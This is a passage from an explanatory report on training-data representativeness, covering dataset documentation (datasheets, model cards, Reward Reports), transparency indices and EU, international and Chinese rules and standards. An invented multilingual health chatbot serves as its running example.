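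One task was to decide whether a picture showed something that travels by air or by land, with animals (birds and horses) as one group and vehicles (planes and cars) as the other. For animals the fit gave σ = 1.9, p = 0.47 and δ = 0.0011, and the middle part was practically zero. With 1,000 animal pictures the predicted error is therefore

1.9² × 1,000^(−0.47) + 0.0011 ≈ 0.14

With 4,000 animal pictures it falls to about 0.07. According to this fit, adding pictures of vehicles would not help with animals at all.

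Another task was to predict which students would earn a certificate in an online course. The loss was the chance that the model would rank a student who didn't earn a certificate above one who did. Doubling the number of students with at most a secondary education from 500 to 1,000, in a training set of about 3,900, would lower the predicted loss for that group only from 0.0056 to 0.0053. A shortage of data from a group that is serious in one task can therefore be almost harmless in another.

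Rolf and colleagues also worked out which mix gives the lowest average error over the whole population. If *p* is the same for every group, each group's best share is proportional to

(population share × σ²)^(1 / (p + 1))

For the health chatbot, suppose that σ is equal for the three languages and that p is 0.5, close to the values for the pictures. The best mix is then about 67% A, 22% B and 11% C. Even a developer who cared only about the average adult should give C twice its share of the population, because C has so few examples that each additional one reduces errors there considerably, while another conversation in A makes little difference.

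In the team's experiments, average error often stayed nearly flat over a wide range of mixes, while the errors of individual groups changed a lot. This suggests that developers can often improve results for a small group without making them much worse for everyone else. Giving extra weight to the group's few existing examples helped most when the group was almost absent, but even then it helped less than a better mix, and on a task with book reviews it increased the error.

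The formula is much less reliable as a planning tool. In one trial, the team drew ten small first samples of book reviews and used each to recommend the best mix of genres for a larger collection. When that collection was eight times the size of the first sample, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%. The assumption that more data never hurts also failed on pictures of skin lesions gathered from several studies. Leaving out the largest study, which contributed 7,401 pictures of harmless lesions to the total of 16,965, improved cancer detection in the others. Rolf and colleagues advise using the recommended mix as one signal among many.

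*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) argues that underrepresented groups don't always gain from more data. It proposes that how strongly a model's internal representations separate the groups predicts how sensitive their results are to the data mix, and it reports support for this across several datasets and models. If that holds up, a developer could learn where new data would help before paying for them. The paper also warns that someone could misuse the argument to avoid collecting data on marginalised people, and that estimates from small samples are uncertain. For a language with 2,000 conversations, an assessor should therefore want to see a training experiment before accepting that more data would be pointless.

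### Checking a claim of diversity

A correct number does not always support the claim a developer bases on it. In *Position*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose makers presented them as diverse or less biased. Only 52.9% of the datasets came with an explicit justification of the need for diverse data, and 56.3% came with details of quality control. Definitions also varied widely. Among four image datasets described as having diverse weather, one distinguished nine kinds of weather and another three.

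Zhao and colleagues borrow a procedure from the social sciences. Dataset makers define what they mean by diversity, choose observable indicators of it, and then test those indicators for reliability and validity. To test reliability, they repeat the collection and check whether the new data have the same properties. To test validity, they check whether an indicator measures the intended kind of diversity, for instance by comparing it with other measures of the same thing.

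Zhao and colleagues apply this to Segment Anything, a dataset of 11 million photographs whose makers claimed several kinds of diversity, including geographic diversity. The makers used clear indicators. For example, they measured an object's size by the area it filled in the picture, and inferred the country from the caption. But a program that reads "Georgia" in a caption may confuse the country with the US state, and a count of countries misses the differences within each one. The makers compared their objects with those in earlier datasets, but for geography they only showed how many pictures came from each country. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking whether the objects actually look different from region to region.

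Nearly half the datasets (48.5%) relied on another kind of evidence, a model's performance on the new data. Zhao and colleagues object that a model may perform well by learning a shortcut, a feature that happens to accompany the right answer.

In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays from one Spanish hospital. The hospital's two scanners had contributed almost equal numbers of training images, 43,047 and 43,413, so the data would pass a test of balance between scanners. But 270 of the 306 collapsed lungs came from one scanner. A model trained on all the images scored 0.796 on the whole test set, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.636 on images from the scanner with most of the cases, and 0.525 on images from the other, which included just three collapsed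 lungs. The team concluded that the model had partly learned to recognise the scanner. Counting the cases of each disease by scanner would have revealed the problem before training.

The same study compared several measures of diversity, including the Vendi score, which extends the "number of equally common groups" from the entropy calculation to data without groups, using the similarity of each item to every other. The team calculated it for the full training set, for each sex and for each scanner, describing the images in three ways. The most diverse set was the images of women when measured with raw pixel values, the full set with the outlines in the picture, and the images from a single scanner with features from a neural network. The detector trained on the images of men performed best, narrowly ahead of the one trained on the full set, although the images of men did not rank as the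 most diverse under any of the three descriptions.

On the X-rays, measures of variety in images or patient records correlated weakly with the models' performance. A measure that compared the training images with the test images correlated more strongly, but it requires a sample of the target. The average similarity between the radiologists' reports also ranked the training sets well, but the sets' values were identical to two decimal places, and the team wants more evidence before relying on it. Five training sets are also very few for judging a correlation.

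These results concern images, and the study's text measures might miss what matters for the health chatbot. The program that compared the reports is multilingual, and such programs usually represent a sentence and its translation similarly. A similarity score could therefore change very little if every conversation in C were removed.

FHIBE, a set of photographs that Sony AI published in 2025 for testing computer vision systems, is an example of a dataset whose makers stated their aims before collecting it. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants gave informed consent and can withdraw their pictures at any time without losing their payment. At least half of them earned 12 or more times the applicable minimum wage. The terms of use forbid training on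 the images, except to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias.

*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports that the dataset missed its target of roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. It has too many younger people and people of African and Asian ancestry, and too few older people. The recruitment rules also narrowed the range of participants, who had to pass a short English test and could not live in mainland China or in four US states, including California and Texas.

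Of FHIBE's images, 44.7% come from Africa, which has less than a fifth of the world's people, and 4.4% come from Europe. The dataset therefore does not reflect the world population, and was never meant to. Its coverage of individual characteristics is unusually broad, but many combinations of characteristics have few images. Xiang and colleagues count 1,234 combinations of age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, with between 1 and 1,129 images each and a median of nine. With nine images, a 10% error rate has a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points either way, and the uncertainty is probably greater because many of the images show the same person.

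## Recording data and models: datasheets, data cards and model cards

The makers of FHIBE reported its missed targets in a datasheet, one of several forms that researchers have proposed since 2018 for documenting datasets and models. These forms list what to report but don't set standards that the data or model must meet. An assessor can use them to find out what a developer did and where to start checking.

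### Datasheets for datasets

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where even a simple component comes with a document giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their version has seven groups of questions about a dataset: its purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and labelling, suitable uses, distribution and maintenance. They want dataset makers to read all the questions before collecting any data, while the plan can still be changed.

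For the same reason, *Datasheets for Datasets* opposes automating the process. It has since become the usual baseline, and *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) aims to extract the same kinds of information with language models. That could save a lot of work on older datasets, but a model cannot recover a fact that nobody wrote down, and it is too late to change how the data were collected.

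If a dataset is a sample, its makers name the larger set and then answer: "Is the sample representative of the larger set (e.g., geographic coverage)?" If it is, they describe how they verified this; if not, they explain why, for instance because they wanted a more diverse range of cases. A developer who wanted that diversity can therefore answer "no" without admitting a fault. Other questions cover the subgroups in the data and their sizes, the dates of collection, the data collectors' pay, and whether the people in the data consented and can withdraw.

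In the invented case, a poor answer to the question on representativeness would be:

> Yes. We collected 200,000 real conversations in all three of the country's languages, so the dataset is representative of the population.

The facts in this answer are true, but it describes no check and leaves out how few conversations are in B and C. The claim about Wikipedia passages quoted earlier, which came from a real datasheet, has the same weakness. A good answer, with some further invented details, might be:

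> No. The larger set is every health question that adults in the country might ask in A, B or C, for themselves or for someone they care for. Our sample comes from people who used our pilot service between March 2024 and February 2026. Speakers of C are 5% of adults, but only 2,000 conversations (1%) are in C. We sorted the conversations in each language by 40 kinds of health problem and four age bands. In C, 71 of the 160 combinations have no conversations, including poisoning in children under five. Two nurses who speak C checked the sorting of 200 conversations and corrected 19. We do not know what people who left the service would have asked.

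The second answer makes the dataset look worse but is much more useful, because an assessor can count the conversations again, repeat the nurses' check and ask why people left. As *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* points out, it is easier to show that a sample does not match a population than to show that it does, so a claim that a dataset is representative needs more evidence than a claim that it is not. The paper also proposes questions on representativeness to add to existing templates.

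### Templates for other readers

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed data statements in 2018 for collections of text and speech. In a data statement, dataset makers describe the variety of language, who spoke or wrote it, who labelled the data and the situation in which the speech or writing was produced. These details matter for the health chatbot because "language C" may include several dialects, and the developer may have found speakers of only one.

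The dataset nutrition label, which Sarah Holland and colleagues proposed in the same year, is a short standard summary modelled on food labels. It suits someone choosing quickly between datasets. Data Cards, from Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues at Google in 2022, are longer summaries for the many people who work with a dataset over its life. They explain why decisions were made, which nobody could work out from the data alone.

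Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019 to document trained models. A model card covers the intended uses, the test data and, most importantly for an assessor, results for separate groups and combinations of groups. It also has a section on the training data, usually less detailed than a datasheet. For the chatbot, a good card would give separate error rates in A, B and C, with margins of error. A speaker of C would learn almost nothing from an average over the present test set, which has only 20 conversations in C.

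Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, describes datasets in a form that both software and people can read. It records a dataset's files, fields and licence in a standard structure, so that search engines can find the dataset and training programs can load it. An extension adds fields for information such as collection, labelling and known biases. A program can then check thousands of datasets for empty fields, but it cannot check whether the developer described the biases honestly.

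### Reward Reports

These templates include little about what a system learns to maximise. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) proposed a separate document for this in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that datasheets and model cards describe something fixed, whereas developers keep retraining a deployed system, partly on how users react to it. The system can also change its users' behaviour, and so the data it learns from next.

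A Reward Report has six sections: basic details of the system, the intended goal, the people and institutions it affects, its technical implementation, its evaluation and its maintenance. Several of the questions bear directly on the training objective:

- Which measurements are part of the reward, and why did the designers choose them?
- If the reward combines several terms, how did the designers decide their relative sizes?
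- Which measurements do the designers monitor but leave out of the reward, and why?
- What standards of performance and safety must the system meet, and where do those standards come from?
- Which events would make the designers revisit the report before the next planned review?

The last section also includes a changelog, in which designers record each update, the reason for it and what they learned. Gilbert and colleagues consider this the main difference from other templates. A related white paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), lists the design choices that carry risks, such as how far ahead a system should plan, how to define its reward and what information to remove.

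The team tried the template on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and meant to improve through users' feedback. The chatbot's designers, who had already published model cards, worked with the team on the report. The exercise raised questions about decisions and responsibility that a table of test results does not cover, such as how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would lead it to take the chatbot offline and who could veto the chatbot's public operation.

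A Reward Report would help the assessor of the health chatbot, who still doesn't know whether anything besides the raters' choices went into the reward. Suppose the developer had added a prediction of users' thumbs-up to the reward, with a weight of 0.2. The datasheet for the 200,000 conversations has no natural place for that weight, but a Reward Report should include it and the reason for choosing it. The report could also list the error rate in C as something to monitor and commit the developer to a review if it rises above 10%. The developer would have to choose that threshold, because the template only provides a space for it.

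The template includes questions about how designers measure the parts of the reward and what biases might arise, but no specific question about the raters' languages, training or pay. The simplest solution is to document the preference data as a dataset too. A datasheet would cover who did the work and what they earned, and a data statement would add their backgrounds.

### What researchers report about annotators

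In practice, researchers often leave such details out. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined how papers on natural language processing (NLP) describe the people who label texts or judge outputs. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers published between 2018 and 2025 in the field's main conferences and one journal for 34 terms such as "human evaluation". They then used a language model to extract the details of each annotation task from the matching papers, which yielded 2,667 tasks in 1,603 papers. About 13% of the tasks were comparisons or preferences, the kind of judgment that RLHF requires.

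| Detail in the paper | 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether annotators received pay | 287 (37.5%) | 1,204 (63.3%) |
| A specific amount of pay | 139 (18.1%) | 605 (31.8%) |
| Usable annotation guidelines | 154 (20.1%) | 756 (39.8%) |
| Training of annotators | 99 (12.9%) | 399 (21.0%) |
| Age of annotators | 6 (0.8%) | 138 (7.3%) |
| Gender of annotators | 8 (1.0%) | 157 (8.3%) |
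| A named measure of agreement | 264 (34.5%) | 798 (42.0%) |

Reporting improved on every line, but for most of the recent tasks, papers still don't state a specific amount of pay, mention training or give a measure of agreement. The last line somewhat exaggerates the problem, because it includes tasks with a single annotator, where there is no agreement to measure. The team expects papers to report age and gender only for tasks such as judging hate speech, where annotators' backgrounds may affect their answers, and warns against collecting sensitive information without need. Papers gave the source of their annotators (90.4% of tasks) and the number of items (86.0%) much more often.

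The team tested the extraction on 72 tasks that people had labelled and discussed until they agreed on an answer. The model matched those answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people agreed before discussion. It matched 97% of the time on whether a paper gave ages, 81% on pay and 53% on the annotators' level of expertise, so the figures for age and pay are more reliable than any figure for expertise. The search was also more likely to find papers that emphasise human annotation, so reporting elsewhere may be worse. A missing detail does not mean bad practice, since researchers may have paid and trained annotators without mentioning it.

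The audit also offers some evidence on whether a checklist changes what people report. In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly body, introduced a checklist covering data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of applicable details its paper reported, and compared the trend before and after 2022. Scores had been rising since 2018. They increased slightly in 2022 and then rose more slowly than before, so the team found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement.

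This could have happened because researchers increasingly used annotators to evaluate models, and papers on evaluation report fewer details than papers that create datasets. But the trend flattened for both evaluation and dataset creation. A similar checklist, introduced at NeurIPS in 2021, may also have already changed reporting habits. Nobody can know how the scores would have changed without the ACL checklist, but the result gives little reason to expect a new form to improve reporting quickly.

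### What companies disclose

Reviewers of academic papers can ask for missing details, but companies decide for themselves, within the law, what to publish about their largest models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. Twenty of the indicators concern training data, including the mix of languages and subjects, the instructions to people who create data, and those people's pay, location and protections.

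The average score across all 100 indicators was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, along with computing power, the use of models and their effects. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the data used for testing.

Part of the fall from 58 comes from changes in method. According to the project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team added indicators and made several existing ones harder to satisfy. The mix of companies also changed. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The scores also depend on effort, since companies that prepared their own reports did considerably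 better than those whose information the researchers had to find.

A developer can publish a model's parameters without publishing its data. Among companies that released their models openly, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the information on training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. But it also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's data and training code along with the parameters, so full disclosure is possible. The health chatbot's developer could have chosen a base model partly for its documentation.

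### Legal duties to publish a summary

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Providers state the amount of data in broad ranges, describe its languages, and list the main sources under headings such as public datasets, licensed data, web pages, users' data and synthetic data. They name the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content scraped, though small companies can give a shorter list. They also describe how they handled copyright holders' opt-outs and illegal content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

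The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, so it emphasizes sources. An assessor can learn less from it about people. A long list of domains may show that a corpus includes websites in C, but not how many pages came from each site or whether any of those pages discuss a child's fever.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to people in the state to post a high-level summary of their training datasets online. The summary must cover, among other things, the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, the collection dates, any use of synthetic data, and whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information. It must also describe how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose, which is probably the item closest to representativeness.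 For the health chatbot, a developer could answer that item with one sentence about health conversations.

Neither duty sets a threshold for representativeness. The AI Act addresses representativeness separately, in Article 10, for high-risk systems. There is little sign so far that European commitments have made training data more transparent. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than others, but mostly for what they disclosed about later stages, such as usage policies. But the team finished scoring by October 2025, only two months after the EU duty began and before AB 2013 took effect.

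### Whether a complete record is enough

A developer could fill in every field accurately, publish the shares of 94%, 5% and 1%, and still release a chatbot that fails speakers of C. Documentation records the developer's choice but doesn't show whether it was a good one. Gebru and colleagues accepted this limit from the start, writing that a datasheet is not meant to verify or prove what a dataset contains. The same limit applies to the transparency index. According to *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a report in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, the index's scores measure what companies disclose, not how good their models are.

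The comparison with electronics shows that dataset documentation lacks common standards. A capacitor's datasheet complements international standards that specify manufacturing conditions and tests, so a buyer can know what a figure means and how to check it. The maker of a dataset, however, usually chooses the subgroups, the measure and the method of checking. Two developers can therefore both write "verified as representative" after doing entirely different checks, and adding more questions to the form would not make their answers comparable.

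Even so, nobody can judge a choice they don't know about. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce parts of a 2023 paper by Haber and colleagues as an example of thorough reporting. Haber's team hired 14 people through an online platform to label 15,000 comments as attacks or not, and published the annotators' nationalities, languages, ages and genders. The team also reported that a comment's three annotators all agreed in only 49.4% of cases. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.314. A reader may conclude that the labels are too unreliable to use, or that people reasonably disagree about what counts as an attack. Without these figures, the dataset would have looked better, and readers could not have debated which interpretation is right.

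*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* warns that when dataset makers don't mention representativeness, later users may come to assume it. This supports the rule in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) that no training dataset should enter an organisation's registry without a datasheet. But both the poor answer and the good answer about the 200,000 conversations would satisfy that rule, so somebody also needs to read the answers and have the power to reject them.

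The assessor of the health chatbot rejects the poor answer and asks for a new one. When the good answer arrives, she counts the conversations again and has another speaker of C check how a random sample was sorted. She now trusts the description, but she still has to decide whether 71 empty combinations are acceptable. She also asks for a datasheet for the preference data and a Reward Report.

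## What laws and technical standards require of training data

The assessor of the health chatbot now trusts the developer's description of the data, but she still doesn't know whether 71 empty combinations of illness and age in language C are too many. A law or technical standard might set a limit. If the country were in the European Union, she would start with Article 10 of the AI Act, which governs data for high-risk AI systems.

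### Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". (Validation data are examples that developers use to adjust a model before the final test.) An earlier draft lacked the qualifiers "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible". The summary at the top of the European Commission's *Article 10* page also omits them, but only the article is binding.

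The data must be good enough for the system's intended purpose and have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the people in relation to whom the provider intends the system to operate. This partly answers the question of whom the data should represent. It suggests that data for software that reads X-rays should represent the patients rather than the doctors who operate the software. But under the article, "appropriate" could mean either reflection, which would give C its 5% share, or coverage, which would give C enough conversations about every serious illness.

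Data must also take account of the place and circumstances in which people will use the system. Conversations in C from a neighbouring country might contain the wrong emergency number or different names for medicines. A provider can meet the requirements with a combination of datasets, so the developer could add a separate collection in C and leave the first unchanged.

Much of Article 10 concerns how providers handle data. They must, for example, state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent, assess whether they have enough suitable data, look for biases that could harm people, and identify gaps and ways to fill them. The good datasheet answer about the 200,000 conversations would cover some of this, because it names the gaps in C, but it doesn't explain how the developer will fill them.

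The article sets no required proportion or sample size. That is reasonable, because the law covers both software that sorts job applications and software that reads X-rays, and no single figure would suit both. But without one, a provider can't know in advance whether a regulator will agree that the data are sufficient.

Article 10 applies to providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies or public bodies that develop a system, or have it developed, and market it under their own name. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs independent approval under other EU laws, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because of its use, for instance in hiring or exams. A chatbot that only explains health information may not be high-risk on either ground, but one that its provider intends for diagnosis could well be a medical device.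 The chatbot's base model is not itself a high-risk system, but its makers have separate duties under Article 53, including technical documentation and the public summary of training content.

Providers assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses. Independent organisations called notified bodies check many of the products, and national authorities can investigate a system once it is on the market.

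### Later dates and a wider exception for sensitive data

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. One reason given in its introduction is that technical standards were late, which left companies facing duties without the technical solutions meant to help them comply. The duties for listed uses were due to begin in August 2026 but now begin on 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Those for products begin on 2 August 2028 (EDRi, *AI Omnibus analysis*, 2026).

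The amendment also lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements for certain products if the law on those products already protects people equally well. If the chatbot were a medical device, an assessor would therefore need to check whether Article 10 still applied in full.

The Omnibus did not change the wording on representativeness. Its main change for data was to the rule on sensitive information, such as ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. A developer cannot calculate an error rate for each ethnic group without some information about people's ethnicity, but EU data protection law generally forbids processing it. Article 10(5) made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, which extends the exception to providers of other AI systems and models,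 and to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their work.

Developers may process the data only if this is strictly necessary to correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work effectively. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. They must also record why they needed the data.

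The argument for the extension is that systems outside the high-risk category can also have harmful biases. The lawmakers cited tools that assess applications for public permits, which could shut some groups out of a service. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary and have a clear scope, according to Mondaq's *EDPB, EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation*. The final text kept "strictly necessary", but EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, still lists the change among those that weaken or complicate safeguards.

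Providers of high-risk systems must look for harmful bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) describes this duty as new. Article 4a extends the permission to use sensitive data for this purpose to other providers, but does not require them to look for bias. The health chatbot's developer could therefore leave ethnicity unexamined without breaking this rule. Language is not on the list of sensitive categories, so sorting by language alone would not require the exception. The conversations are still sensitive, because people describe their health in them.

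### The European drafts on datasets and bias

The AI Act relies on harmonised standards for technical detail. These are European standards that the European Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. Under the Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, regulators presume that a high-risk system that follows a cited standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write the standards for the AI Act in a joint committee, JTC 21.

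Two of the committee's drafts concern training data. The first, prEN 18284, covers how to create and manage datasets. According to the German standards body DIN's project page, *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the draft defines metrics and a method for assessing characteristics such as representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. It is therefore the document most likely to explain how to measure what Article 10 requires.

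The companion draft, prEN 18283, defines measures and requirements for managing bias, both in the data and from the design of an algorithm. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) covers bias that the provider and deployer do not want, according to their own specification of the system. A developer who never considered speakers of C in the specification might therefore argue that poor answers in C fall outside the draft, although the draft also has to fit the AI Act.

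James Davenport, who convenes the working group responsible for both drafts, outlined them in June 2025 in the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025). The dataset draft has separate chapters on raw data and on annotations. It also covers the release, maintenance and retirement of datasets and keeping test data independent of training data. The bias draft has a process for assessing bias in datasets and methods for reducing it. Davenport wrote "help welcomed" next to its section on measures of bias.

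Davenport also explained why the committee was not standardising Article 10(5), the rule on sensitive data. The rule was a conditional permission, so it contained no requirement for a standard to fulfil. The committee also lacked specific knowledge and had little earlier work to build on. He asked how anyone could standardise the phrases "cannot be effectively fulfilled" and "strictly necessary". Both phrases are now in Article 4a, which applies to many more organisations, so the difficulty remains. Each developer has to argue separately whether synthetic data would have been good enough, which depends on the bias and the quality of the synthetic data.

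The drafts are late. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the two organisations agreed on exceptional measures to have the AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026, including having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. As of February 2026, the committee planned to send both data drafts to the Commission by 15 June, before opening them to public comment, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet for Luxembourg's standards users, still listed both as under development.

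DIN's project page for the bias draft lists an English version dated November 2026, which suggests that public comment was about to begin or had just begun. Its page for the dataset draft lists no such version. The Commission cited EN 18286, discussed below, in the Official Journal a year after the draft went out for public comment. If the bias draft takes as long, the Commission will cite it only weeks before the duties for listed uses begin in December 2027, and it could cite the dataset draft even later.

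The committee has also published a report on data governance and a specification on unwanted bias. But as *Standardised bias?* points out, these are recommendations, not standards. The specification also covers only classification and regression, in which a model assigns a category or predicts a number, so it was not written for chatbots.

### What a process standard leaves undecided

EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, sets requirements for a quality management system, the procedures and responsibilities through which a provider ensures its products comply with the law. It does not directly address datasets or bias. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act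 regulatory purposes*.

Agreement was difficult even on procedures. According to ETUC, the draft had received 1,288 comments and too little support from the national members when the public comment period ended in January 2026, so the committee had to revise it.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), in the version sent out for comment, required providers to have systems for collecting, labelling, filtering, storing and otherwise handling data. Providers had to define processes for deciding what data they needed and for planning, preparing and retiring that data. They also had to set criteria for suppliers, including those providing training data and annotation services. The clause on data management gave no measure of representativeness and set no minimum amount of data for any group.

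The draft required acceptance limits for tests, in the form of "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures", but the provider chose them. If the chatbot's developer requires at least 1,000 conversations in each language, the collection passes, because C has 2,000. If the developer requires 5,000, the collection fails. It also fails if the rule is at least one conversation in every combination of health problem and age band, because 71 combinations in C are empty. The draft required tests to suit the system's purpose, which gives an auditor some grounds to challenge a limit that is far too low, but it contained no method for choosing between these three rules.

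An auditor can use such a standard to find out which limit a provider chose, who approved it and whether the data met it. Having a limit is better than having none, but meeting it doesn't show that the data are sufficiently representative. According to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Arthur Cox, the presumption of compliance covers Article 17, on quality management. A provider who follows EN 18286 still has to show separately that the data satisfy Article 10.

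### International measures of data quality

The ISO/IEC 5259 series, from two international standards organisations, predates the European drafts and applies to any organisation that uses data for analytics or machine learning. According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2024), part 2 provides a model of data quality, measures of that quality and guidance on reporting the results. The model separates representativeness, diversity and balance, much as an assessor must distinguish reflection from coverage.

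The ISO/IEC 5259 standard is for organisations that want to achieve their own data quality objectives, so each organisation decides what result is good enough. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality but defines no detailed process, methods or metrics (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3*, 2024). Part 4 describes a general process for training and test data, including labelling (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4*, 2024).

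On 26 November 2026 IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, relayed a report from the state broadcaster CCTV that European bodies had adopted part 4, whose development Chinese experts led. The report described the standard as an important technical reference for assessing AI compliance in more than 30 European countries, but did not name the bodies. CEN and CENELEC may have adopted the text as a European standard, since CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2025) shows that they consulted on it between January and April 2025.

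Adoption alone would not make part 4 a way to satisfy Article 10, because the standard would also have to be cited in the Official Journal. Standards bodies can adopt an international standard for other reasons. They proposed adopting ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI in organisations, though ETUC noted that nobody intended it to be harmonised under the AI Act. Part 4 is also a framework for a process, so a company could follow it carefully and still have too few conversations in C.

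### ETSI's metrics and the Spanish guide

ETSI, a third European standards organisation, has published formulas for 18 metrics in its technical report TR 104 180, according to Help Net Security's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*. The metrics fall into four categories. The first covers basics such as completeness, accuracy and duplicates, and the second covers whether the data are available, documented and up to date. The other two cover fairness between groups of people and the protection of their privacy. An open-source tool calculates the scores for any dataset.

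The report applies the metrics to readings from aircraft engines and to a US census dataset that researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The engine data did well. In the census data, about 31% of men but only about 11% of women earned more than that amount, and the report treats this ratio of nearly three to one as a warning sign of bias.

The warning is useful because a model that learns from these records may predict lower incomes for women, but the ratio does not measure representativeness. If men really were almost three times as likely to earn that much, a representative sample would produce the same warning. The calculation uses only the percentage of high earners within each sex, so the warning could appear whether the sample had equal numbers of men and women or one woman for every hundred men. To find out whether women are underrepresented, an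 assessor has to compare their share of the data with their share of the target population.

The census data also failed on privacy. Personal information was in plain text, and age, race, sex and country together were enough to single out some individuals. An assessor needs those details to count small subgroups, so removing them would improve the privacy score but make it harder to discover that, say, older women from one country are almost absent. Developers can reduce this conflict by restricting access to the detailed records and publishing only counts, though a count of one can still identify somebody.

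Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written advice for companies on Article 10. *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* (Valín, 2026) summarises the agency's guide to data, which covers five phases, from deciding what information a system needs to deleting the data securely. The agency advises collecting data from different sources and checking their quality at the original source, so that later checks only have to confirm that the data arrived intact. It also recommends recording who was responsible for each measure.

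The guide makes anonymisation the default for sensitive data. Developers may use pseudonyms, which somebody with the key can trace back to a person, only if anonymisation would "significantly" reduce the accuracy of bias detection. The guide does not specify how large a reduction counts as significant. It refers to Article 10(5), so readers now have to apply its advice to Article 4a. AESIA's guide to transparency adds that customers should be able to judge whether the training sample is representative for their purpose. This is sensible, since a hospital in a region where most people speak C needs different data from one in the capital.

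### China's limits on unlawful content

China's rules include numerical requirements. The government's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of training data. In February 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards issued TC260-003, a technical document on how to check whether services meet basic security requirements.

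Before collecting data from a source, a provider had to assess it, and could not use the source if more than 5% of its content was unlawful or harmful. The provider had to check again after collection, with the same limit. For the training data as a whole, TC260-003 required two samples:

- People examined at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% had to be acceptable.
- Software examined at least 10% of the data with keywords and classifiers, and at least 98% had to be acceptable.

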